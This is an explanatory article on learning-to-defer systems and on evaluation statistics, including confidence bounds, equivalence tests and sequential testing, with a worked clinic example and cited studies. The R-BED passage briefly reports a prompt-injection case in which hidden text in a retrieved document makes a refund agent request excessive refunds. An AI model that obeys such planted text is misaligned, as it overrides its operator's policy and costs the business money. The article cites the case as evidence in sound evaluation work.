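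Bary and colleagues report that their method can save up to 91.3% of the expert labels. That figure is based on the lower end of the estimated range and a comparison with a learned method that starts from an untrained classifier. Compared with the version that starts from a trained classifier, the saving is 87% by the same calculation. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases of a class, so unlike a trained router, it could not learn that a radiologist reads tumours well in ordinary tissue but badly in dense tissue.

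### Choosing what the expert sees

So far, the information available to each expert has been fixed. Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose both the expert and any extra information the expert receives, such as a test result or a retrieved document. The system must choose before seeing that information. The best rule picks the combination of expert and information with the lowest total of expected errors, the price of the information, and the expert's fee.

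Suppose a blood test carries a penalty equal to 0.05 errors. Consulting the clinic's radiologist carries no penalty, and consulting a specialist carries a penalty of 0.02. On a certain kind of scan, the radiologist is wrong 20% of the time without the test and 5% with it, while the specialist is wrong 12% of the time without the test and 10% with it.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
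| Radiologist | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Specialist | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 |

The best choice is the radiologist with the test, although the specialist is the better choice when neither has it. A system that chose the expert before considering the test would wrongly pick the specialist.

One natural surrogate loss multiplies a smooth loss for choosing the expert by a smooth loss for choosing the information. Montreuil and colleagues prove that it is inconsistent. In their example, one expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without the information. With exponential losses, however, the surrogate ranks experts by twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. It therefore favors the second expert,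 because the first expert's score includes the high cost of using the information, even though nobody would choose that option.

Treating every pair of expert and information as an extra class avoids this error, but it wastes data when many training records lack the extra information. If half of the records include a test result, the usual correction counts those records twice and the others as zero. The estimated loss then varies with the number of tests in the sample, even if the expert's error rate with the test is constant. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one expert without extra information as a reference, because every training record shows whether that expert was right. They estimate how often each pair fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then average the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. If a pair fails 10% of the time when the reference is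 right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. On two datasets, one of which involves checking claims against retrieved passages, this method had the lowest average loss at every price of information they tried. They measured these results on the same development data they used to choose the reference expert.

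## Does handing cases over lead to better decisions?

In the clinic, handing cases over raises system accuracy from 90% to 92.6% under Rule A and to 94% under Rule B. Rule B does better despite its worse selective risk because it hands over scans on which the radiologist is much better than the classifier.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on the 200 deferred scans | 62% | 70% |
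| Radiologist's accuracy on the same scans | 75% | 90% |
| Gain on the deferred scans | 13 points | 20 points |
| Gain over all 1,000 scans | 2.6 points | 4 points |
| Readings for each error avoided | 7.7 | 5 |

*Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* compared several methods of estimating uncertainty. The methods differed on AURC and other standard scores but performed about equally well when combined with doctors.

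### The effect on the cases handed over

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask how it affects the deferred cases. The effect on one case is 1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 if both would be right or both wrong. Averaging this effect over the deferred scans gives the 13 points for Rule A and the 20 points for Rule B.

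The gain in system accuracy is the share of cases deferred times the effect, or 0.2 × 20 = 4 points under Rule B. Most papers report only system accuracy, so readers can't see the effect on the deferred cases. Suppose two systems both gain 2 points, but the first defers 10% of its cases and the second defers 50%. The effects are 20 and 4 points, and the second system uses five times as much of the expert's time.

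The calculation requires both the model's answer and the expert's answer on every deferred case. A development team can usually run its own model on those cases, but an outside auditor may see only the expert's answers. A hospital where radiologists used to read every scan now lacks their answers on the scans that the classifier keeps.

Palomba and colleagues estimate how deferral affects accuracy with a regression discontinuity, a method from 1960. The system gives each case a deferral score and defers the cases above a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, so the analyst can compare the expert's accuracy just above it with the model's accuracy just below it. To do this, the analyst fits a line to the results on each side, using only cases near the threshold, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. For example, if a classifier is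 right on 82% of the scans just below the threshold and a radiologist is right on 85% of those just above it, the effect of deferral is 3 percentage points.

This number applies only at the threshold, so the clinic could not work out the 13 or 20 points from it. But it shows which way to move the threshold. If the effect is positive, deferring slightly more cases would raise system accuracy, and if it is negative, deferring slightly fewer would. At the best threshold, the effect is about zero.

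The method assumes that neither the model's accuracy nor the expert's changes abruptly at the threshold, which would be false if experts tried harder on cases they knew were deferred. The framework also assumes that the result on one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers, and both assumptions are doubtful when people receive the cases.

Palomba and colleagues trained seven systems on one artificial and four real datasets, using existing human labels as the expert's answers. The systems ranged from one that defers on low confidence alone to ones trained with the Mozannar–Sontag, one-versus-all and realizable-consistent losses. For each dataset they analysed the most accurate system in detail, which probably makes deferral look a little better than if they had chosen a system in advance. With 10% of cases deferred, the effect of deferral was 26.5 points on CIFAR-10 photographs,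 29.5 on hate speech and 41.7 on the artificial data. On chest X-rays it peaked at 20.9 points with 20% deferred.

Having the expert label every case raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on both the photographs and the hate speech. Deferring a tenth of the photographs raised overall accuracy on them more, by about 2.7 points.

Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy photographs, was the exception. There the model was better than a single volunteer, and deferring more than 30% of the cases lowered accuracy. Deferring 10% and 20% seemed to help, by 9.6 and 6.8 points respectively on the deferred cases, but neither result was significant after correcting for 665 tests.

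On the X-rays, the effect reached 26.2 points for male patients but was smaller and not significant for female patients. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. However, a non-significant result from a test set of only about 880 images doesn't show that deferral has no benefit for women. The results are still a good reason to calculate the effect separately for each group of patients.

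On the artificial data, the regression discontinuity estimates correctly showed whether the system should defer more or fewer cases. The estimated effect of deferring was negative when the system deferred 70% of cases or more and positive when it deferred 40% or less, and system accuracy peaked between those rates. On the real datasets, many of the estimates were too uncertain to guide that choice.

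### When the larger model is the worse one

Deferral leads to worse decisions if the expert is less accurate on the deferred cases than the model that deferred them, and this can happen even when the expert is a larger model. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomised trials and decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. Li then calculated the effect of deferring some of the 1,218 test questions to Gemma 4 31B, a general model almost eight times as large that had not been trained on this task.

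| Share deferred | Small model's least confident answers | Random questions | Perfect choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.69% | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% | 95.73% |

The larger model alone was right on 87.52% of the questions. It could correct the small model on 37 questions, which sets the limit for deferral at 95.73%, but it was wrong on 100 that the small model got right. A good rule has to defer the 37 without deferring the 100. Deferring the least confident tenth of questions gained eight right answers, which could be due to chance. Deferring the next tenth lost 20 right answers.

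Most of the small model's errors were among its low-confidence answers, with 64 of the 89 in the 243 answers it was least confident in. But those questions were also hard for the larger model, which answered 69% of them correctly, compared with 74% for the small model.

Deferring at random did less damage than deferring by confidence at 30% and 50% because it handed over some of the questions where the small model is most confident. The two models do almost equally well on that half of the questions, so deferring them changes little. The larger model gets 63 fewer questions right overall, and 61 of that shortfall comes from the other half, which a confidence rule defers first.

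A deferral rule learned from separate data did no better than deferring when confidence was low. Li points out that there were too few correctable errors to learn much from. The larger model also cost about eight times as much to run ($2.44 per 1,000 questions instead of $0.30), and the released model does not defer any cases.

A confidence rule can also fail when the second model is a specialist, though in Li's test the small model was the specialist. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) found that such a rule can also fail when some labels are wrong.

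### How people react when a model defers

Experiments that reuse old labels assume that people would judge a deferred case as they did before any model was involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with 198 paid participants, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant judged 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred. The photographs came with the AI's prediction, a note that the AI had deferred, both, or neither.

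People were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and on 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without that message.

The prediction did harm because people followed it, especially when they were unsure. Compared with no message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those the model got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could help less.

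This balance depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing the prediction would start to help once the model was right on about 63%. The clinic's classifier is right on 62% of the scans that Rule A defers and 70% of those that Rule B defers, so we can't conclude from the experiment what the radiologist should see, even if radiologists reacted as these participants did. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact findings to carry over to other tasks or to experts.

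*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that in a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Palomba and colleagues attribute these results to a system that considers where people outperform the model, as Rule B does.

Doctors did less well in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In an online survey, 259 clinicians from nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. With AI, a random half of the clinicians saw its score for each of these conditions. The others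 saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones. The results below cover only conditions whose scores the system withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, as a share of patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, as a share of patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

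Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The clinicians had to acknowledge beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

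The patients assessed without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the change from the baseline. That would fit the nearly equal rates of missed treatment in the two AI groups. Separately, the test favored deferral because the researchers used the correct diagnosis to decide which scores to withhold. A real system would have to predict which scores were wrong, and would leave some of them on the screen.

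The results may differ because of what people could still see when the classifier deferred. In the Serengeti, people had one question to answer about each photograph, and the note covered it. The clinicians had to make three decisions about each patient and often saw scores for some conditions but not others. A clinic whose classifier checks scans for several diseases at once is closer to the second situation, so it should probably tell radiologists explicitly that "deferred" does not mean "unlikely".

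### A lopsided pile of cases

People also react to the mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods hand over a disproportionate share of cases from whichever class is rare in the training data. In their chest X-ray data, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each deferred 10% of the test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing the condition. With other datasets, the researchers made one class rare in training but not in the test, and in some tests that class made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

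In one study, 226 people looked at 150 deferred photographs of galaxies and judged whether each galaxy was smooth. They classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when one in ten photographs showed a smooth galaxy, 72% when half did, and 62% when nine in ten did.

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to make the opposite mistake and miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong than those who changed it after a short one. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not astronomers.

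The clinic may not face this problem. If 3.2% of patients have a disease and the system defers 10% of all scans, including those of half the ill patients, about 16% of the deferred scans show the disease, so the radiologist still sees mostly healthy people. For 90% of the deferred scans to show the disease, the training data would have to badly misrepresent the clinic's patients. But the finding undermines the assumption that an expert's accuracy on one scan doesn't depend on which others arrive with it.

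### Choosing when to show the model's answer

A system can decide case by case whether to show a person the model's prediction. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People gave a first estimate, and the system showed its risk score only when it predicted the score would be more accurate than theirs. Their predictions were better than when the system always showed the score. Another option, which *Unequal Uncertainty* calls selective friction, is to show an uncertain prediction with a warning that slows the person down.

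*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a router that, for each of 14 conditions on each X-ray, can accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the AI's answer. The paper uses radiologists' readings of 324 X-rays, made with and without AI help for an earlier study.

The AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A router that chose only between the AI and unaided radiologists reached 92.0%, so learning to defer was no more accurate than using the AI alone. When the router could also choose radiologists with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of the decisions went to a person.

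That is a surprisingly large gain from adding an option that is only slightly better on average. It is possible if AI help is very useful for some conditions and harmful for others. But the 97.5% is the best result from many combinations of router and input on a small set of images, so it may be partly luck. On two larger collections, the third option raised accuracy from 95.0% to 98.8% and from 95.3% to 96.9%, but the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its help. On the 324 X-rays, training the router to predict whether each reader would be right worked better than training it with a surrogate loss from the theory of learning to defer, which reached 94.4% at most.

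### Limited time and few labels

The clinic's radiologist can read 200 scans, and the benefit of those readings depends on how well the system picks them. *READY or Not* measured this for AI agents that audit patient records, with a clinician reviewing some of the audits. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, Sonnet 5 would need 96 fewer reviews, even though it was slightly less accurate alone.

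Experts also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with workload. Each deferral therefore affects the expert's accuracy on later cases, so the router has to plan for the whole shift. It may send the expert a hard case early on and give a similar one to the model at the end.

Suppose the radiologist's error rate under Rule B is 10% on the first 100 scans but 20% on the last 100. That adds 10 errors and lowers system accuracy from 94% to 93%. Deferring those last 100 scans still helps, because the classifier gets 30% of the Rule B scans wrong. If the radiologist's error rate went above 30%, the clinic would do better to let the classifier decide the remaining scans.

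A system needs data on how well an expert performs to determine which cases to hand over. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object that learning to defer often requires unrealistic data, such as a human prediction for every training case or correct labels that don't come from the same people. In many workplaces, each case goes to one person, whose decision becomes the official record. A system trained on such records would treat that person's decisions as always correct.

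Sun and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. Up to ten radiologists had read each X-ray, but not the same ones every time. A separate router for each radiologist would have had too few examples, so they pooled the readings into those of one average expert. This made training possible but gave up a main benefit of learning about experts, because the router could no longer learn that one radiologist is good at fractures and another at heart disease.

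### When the data change

A learned router relies on patterns in past cases, and these may not hold for a new camera or a new kind of fraud. A plain uncertainty score might be more robust because it isn't trained to defer. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They measured accuracy on the photographs each method did not defer, giving equal weight to eyes with and without glaucoma.

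On ordinary test images, both learned methods deferred the right cases at first, but accuracy on the remaining images began to fall once one method deferred more than about 15% of images and the other more than about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large jumps in how many images they deferred. One method mainly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly, much like the methods Pesenti and colleagues tested.

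Deferring more cases steadily improved performance when the uncertainty score came from the softmax response, a Bayesian network or SWAG, but worsened it with Monte Carlo dropout. A Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. SWAG estimates such a range from the values the weights take late in training. Both then make several predictions with different weights and measure how much the predictions vary.

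The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise. Blurring changed little. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended. The Bayesian network's scores were so close to zero that setting a threshold would be impractical. One learned method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept those it got wrong.

This is good evidence that SWAG does better than these two learned methods on noisy images, but it doesn't test the main advantage of learning to defer, which is learning where a doctor does better than the model. Neither method could learn that, because the comparison included no human readings and both methods used a fixed penalty for deferring. By the same measure, the clinic's Rule A would beat Rule B.

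Blur and noise are also mild compared with a real change. Wundram and Baumgartner tested the models on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, and none classified them acceptably. They didn't compare deferral on these photographs, since no threshold can make up for a classifier that fails on nearly everything.

The two approaches can also work together. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In an earlier version, described in Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same name, the system sends unfamiliar cases straight to people and uses learned deferral for the rest. Pearson, Alves and colleagues tested two such methods on fraud detection, where the patterns change, some errors cost more than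 others, human predictions are scarce and reviewers have limited time. Both methods outperformed the leading existing ones and were better calibrated.

Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply the same caution to the router, which chooses whether the model or an expert decides each case. A badly fitted router can ruin the whole system, so theirs can return both "model" and "expert" when the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

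Sending every unfamiliar case to a person takes the most human time when the data change most. If a new scanner made 400 of the clinic's 1,000 scans look unfamiliar, the radiologist could read only 200 of those. The clinic would have to find another reader, delay the other 200 scans or accept the classifier's answers on images unlike any it was trained on.

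## When should an evaluation return no verdict?

Suppose a hospital will adopt the clinic's system only if it gets at most 8% of patients wrong. The hospital is judging a claim about the whole system, which consists of the classifier, the radiologist and the rule that divides the scans between them. It tests the system on 1,000 new scans and again finds 74 errors under Rule A and 60 under Rule B.

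### Three outcomes

Both observed rates are below 8%, but another 1,000 patients would give slightly different ones. The hospital therefore calculates a confidence interval for each result, the range of true error rates consistent with it. The upper end is the exact binomial bound that the clinic used to choose its threshold. If the true rate were below the lower end, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing at least as many errors as were observed.

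The result supports the claim if the whole interval is at or below 8% and refutes it if the whole interval is above 8%. If 8% falls inside the interval, the claim is unresolved.

| System | Errors in 1,000 | True error rates that fit | "At most 8%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 8.5% to 11.7% | Refuted |
| Rule A | 74 | 6.1% to 8.9% | Unresolved |
| Rule B | 60 | 4.8% to 7.4% | Supported |

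With 1,000 scans, 65 or fewer errors support the claim, 95 or more refute it, and any number in between is inconclusive. The hospital has to set the limit before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at Rule A's interval, choose a limit of 9% and declare success.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the same rule to an invented law firm. An AI application drafts legal memos, lawyers review them, and the firm accepts serious defects in at most 3% of the final memos. On one type of request, 1 of 200 memos is defective, and the upper bound of 2.35% supports the claim that the defect rate is within this limit. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%, so the claim about these conditions is unresolved. On another type of request, 18 of 200 are defective, and the lower bound of 5.90%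 refutes the claim. The firm can't combine the first two sets of memos to get a narrower interval, because the second claim is only about searches with irrelevant cases.

Some groups of cases are too small to support a demanding claim, whatever the result. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) compares a lower bound on the accuracy of automatically accepted answers with a target fixed in advance. One group, from a hospital's liver patients, had 60 such answers. Even if all 60 were right, the paper's method would give a lower bound of 95.7%, so this group could not support a higher target.

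### How many cases does a claim need?

More scans would narrow Rule A's interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, the upper bound is roughly *p* + 1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the rate stays at 7.4%, the bound reaches 8% when

*n* = 1.645² × 0.074 × 0.926 / 0.006² ≈ 5,150.

The exact bound is slightly wider and needs about 5,600 scans. Halving the gap between the observed rate and the limit, here 0.006, would require about four times as many scans, because the calculation squares the gap. The observed rate may also change in a new test. If the true rate is 7.4%, a new test of 5,600 scans has only about an even chance of supporting the claim, and the hospital would need about 12,300 scans for an 80% chance.

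Tests of rare failures often find none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the rate is at most *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 10%, the result is 28.4, so 29 clean trials are enough. For small limits, the result is close to 3 divided by the limit.

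| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A good system can easily miss such a target. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, the chance of 2,995 clean trials is only 22%. A single failure would leave the claim unresolved rather than refuting it.

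*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, applies this arithmetic to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The claim is that a check on the server lets through at most 10% of refunds above the permitted amount. Testers force 25 such attempts and none succeeds, but the upper bound on the share let through is 13.7% (by a slightly stricter calculation than the one above), so the claim is unresolved. A later test of 60 attempts, all of which fail, lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Here, text hidden in a retrieved document makes the agent request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 trials, which refutes the claim that such text can't override the refund policy.

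For very small tests, it may be better to report no interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a program that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Even 15 trials without a failure would only support the claim that the failure rate is at most 18%. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics. Readers of the rest can't tell a supported claim from an unresolved one without doing the calculation themselves.

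### Finding no difference does not show equality

Suppose the hospital had tested Rule A and Rule B on separate groups of 1,000 patients. The difference of 1.4 percentage points would not be statistically significant, since its 95% interval runs from 0.8 points in favour of Rule A to 3.6 points in favour of Rule B. But the hospital could not conclude that the rules are equally good, because a difference of 3 points also fits the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a standard significance test can reject equality but cannot support it. A test with very few patients would almost never find a difference, even if one existed.

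To support a claim of equality, the hospital must choose a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests check that the true difference is neither above the margin nor below its negative. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie within the margin. The hospital's 90% interval runs from 0.4 points in favour of Rule A to 3.2 in favour of Rule B, so with a margin of 2 points, equivalence is unresolved. A weaker claim, non-inferiority, requires only that one system is not worse than the other by more than the margin.

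Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. Compression stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run. None of the claims had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and five gave too little information for a numerical check. Singh calls the claims insufficiently supported, not false.

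Similar scores can hide many opposite changes. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, averaging over five runs. Their accuracy was 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of only 0.58 points. But on 17.66% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong. This rate of disagreement, *d*, determines how many problems a test of equivalence needs when both versions answer the same ones. For a margin *m*, the number is

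*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²,

which gives an 80% chance of success if the versions are truly equal. With *d* = 0.1766 and *m* = 0.02, the answer is 2,730, almost three times the number tested.

A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. At typical rates of disagreement, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but only 749 on the harder GPQA, because compression changes fewer answers there. A margin of 1 point on MMLU requires 8,656 questions.

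### Testing until there is an answer

An evaluator can run more tests on an unresolved claim. For the law firm with 2 defective memos in 200, eight more memos without a defect would bring the upper bound just below 3%, which is enough for a verdict. But if the firm would have stopped at 200 after a good result, testing more after a disappointing one gives it an extra chance to pass by luck.

Testing repeatedly as data come in raises the chance of a false alarm. If two systems are equally good and a researcher tests once for a difference at the 5% level, that chance is 5%. If the researcher instead tests at five equally spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result, it is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

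Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that accounts for this by making "continue" one of three choices after every case. Suppose the hospital wants to distinguish a good error rate of 6% from a bad one of 10%. It keeps a running ratio of the results' probability under the bad rate to their probability under the good rate, starting at 1. Each error multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.06 = 1.67, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.90/0.94 = 0.957. If the hospital allows a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in each direction, it accepts the bad rate when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and the good rate when it falls to 1/19. Otherwise it reads another scan. The test would end after six errors in a row from the start, or after 68 correct decisions in a row.

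Wald's test takes about 260 scans on average if the true rate is 6%, and about 220 if it is 10%. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 490. Wald's test limits the errors at 6% and 10%, but if the true rate is in between, it can end with either verdict, so it doesn't resolve the claim "at most 8%". The hospital gets a quick answer because it has accepted that the test won't reliably distinguish a rate of 7.4% from one of 8.4%.

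Checking after every case is often impractical, so researchers also use tests with a planned number of looks at the data. Stuart Pocock's 1977 correction applies the same stricter significance level at every look. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, that level is about 1.6% with five looks and about 1.1% with ten. The test can stop early if the evidence is strong, but if it runs to the end, it needs somewhat more data than a test with a single look.

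A test of this kind can stop for several reasons:

- **Efficacy:** the difference is clear even by the stricter standard.
- **Equivalence:** the interval lies within a margin fixed in advance.
- **Futility:** a useful result has become unlikely. If the hospital plans to test 1,000 scans and finds 50 errors in the first 500, it can make at most 15 more and still support the 8% claim, so it may as well stop.

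Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to stored results for 206 models that answer questions about images, using a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. Stopping once a model's score was known to within ±2.5 points took 80% less computation than running the full benchmark. Reaching ±2 points took about 30% of the questions, and ±1.5 took about half. Answering the rest narrowed the range only to about ±1.35, partly because the overall score weights small and large datasets equally, and extra questions from the large ones do little to reduce the uncertainty.

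The savings were smaller when the goal was to find the better of two models. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs remained unresolved. Treating models within 2 points of each other as equivalent let the method stop early on many of the closest pairs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, reports the same pattern across such methods.

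A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential method. The sequential method had an advantage because it could use all 14,400 questions when needed. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs, so the 76% probably includes some false differences.

Pocock's correction requires a planned number of looks, but newer methods based on e-values do not. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the hospital bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is 8% or more. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.94/0.92 after each correct decision and by 0.06/0.08 after each error. If the true rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.94 + 0.06 = 1, so the game is fair. At any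 higher rate, the hospital loses on average. If the true rate is 8% or more, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for continuous monitoring.

The hospital can check this stake as often as it likes and stop at any time. It can also add a later batch of scans, because e-values from successive batches can be multiplied, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. However, the test needs stronger evidence than a fixed-size test. After 1,000 scans with Rule B's 60 errors, the stake is 19.2, so the claim would still be unresolved unless the stake had passed 20 earlier. The same scans support the claim in a fixed-size test.

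### When more trials do not help

All of these methods depend on the trials measuring the right thing. Reynolds gives an example in which two good results provide no evidence about the claim of interest. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own texts. But suppose the search misses a decisive court ruling on 20% of requests, and the lawyers aren't instructed to look for missing rulings. One in five final memos is then defective, and a million more trials of either kind would not reveal it.

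Reynolds finds such gaps by comparing the test with the intended use on five features: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Any difference requires its own evidence. The hospital's test covers its current scanners and the current version of the classifier, so testing that version on more scans would not resolve a claim about next year's version.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) describes similar gaps in tests of AI products. For example, a test may count a refund as a success without checking whether the customer owned the account. Tests that search for failures can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't measure how often it will happen, because the testers chose the cases to provoke it. Such evidence may not support a claim about safety, but it may still be enough for a decision, since one confirmed case of a dangerous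 failure can justify a repair even if nobody knows how common it is.

Records can also be too incomplete to show what happened. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored how much of an AI agent's decision someone could reconstruct from its logs. Four sets of logs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a log doesn't record whether the agent had permission to act, more runs logged the same way will not show whether it respected its permissions. The remedy is to record the missing field and run the test again.

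An evaluation needs to report why a claim is unresolved. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides inconclusive results into "audit incomplete" and "statistical uncertainty". The paper audits claims that an AI research agent needed its experiments to reach a result. In two tests with real data, 96 fresh agents tried to match the result without the experimental measurements, and none succeeded. This supports a success rate of at most 4.7% for such agents, with 99% confidence. A further check of whether truthful feedback from experiments helped was inconclusive in both tests. One test had usable results for only 59 of 60 planned control pairs, so it counted as incomplete. The other had all 60 but too much statistical uncertainty. More pairs could resolve the second case, but the first needs a complete audit.

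Evaluator errors also need a separate category. *EIO-Agents* (2026) marks a ruling "evidence invalid" if the evaluator's support for it does not hold up. In three example records, a jury of AI models produced 77 such rulings, 70 of them because the juror quoted words that did not appear in any source. Counting these as failures by the agent would blame it for the jury's mistakes. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) recommends that an evaluator refuse to score cases that its data do not support.

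Several proposals from 2026 define such statuses formally, but most have had little or no testing:

| Proposal | Possible statuses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | Supported, refuted, unresolved, not applicable | None yet; one invented example and seven hypotheses for later tests |
| Reynolds | Supported, defeated, unresolved | An invented legal study |
| Palia and colleagues | Supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting, indeterminate | None yet; offered as a reporting aid |
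| Ning and colleagues | Pass, refuted, inconclusive, not evaluated | Controlled cases and two tests with real data, all run by the researchers themselves |

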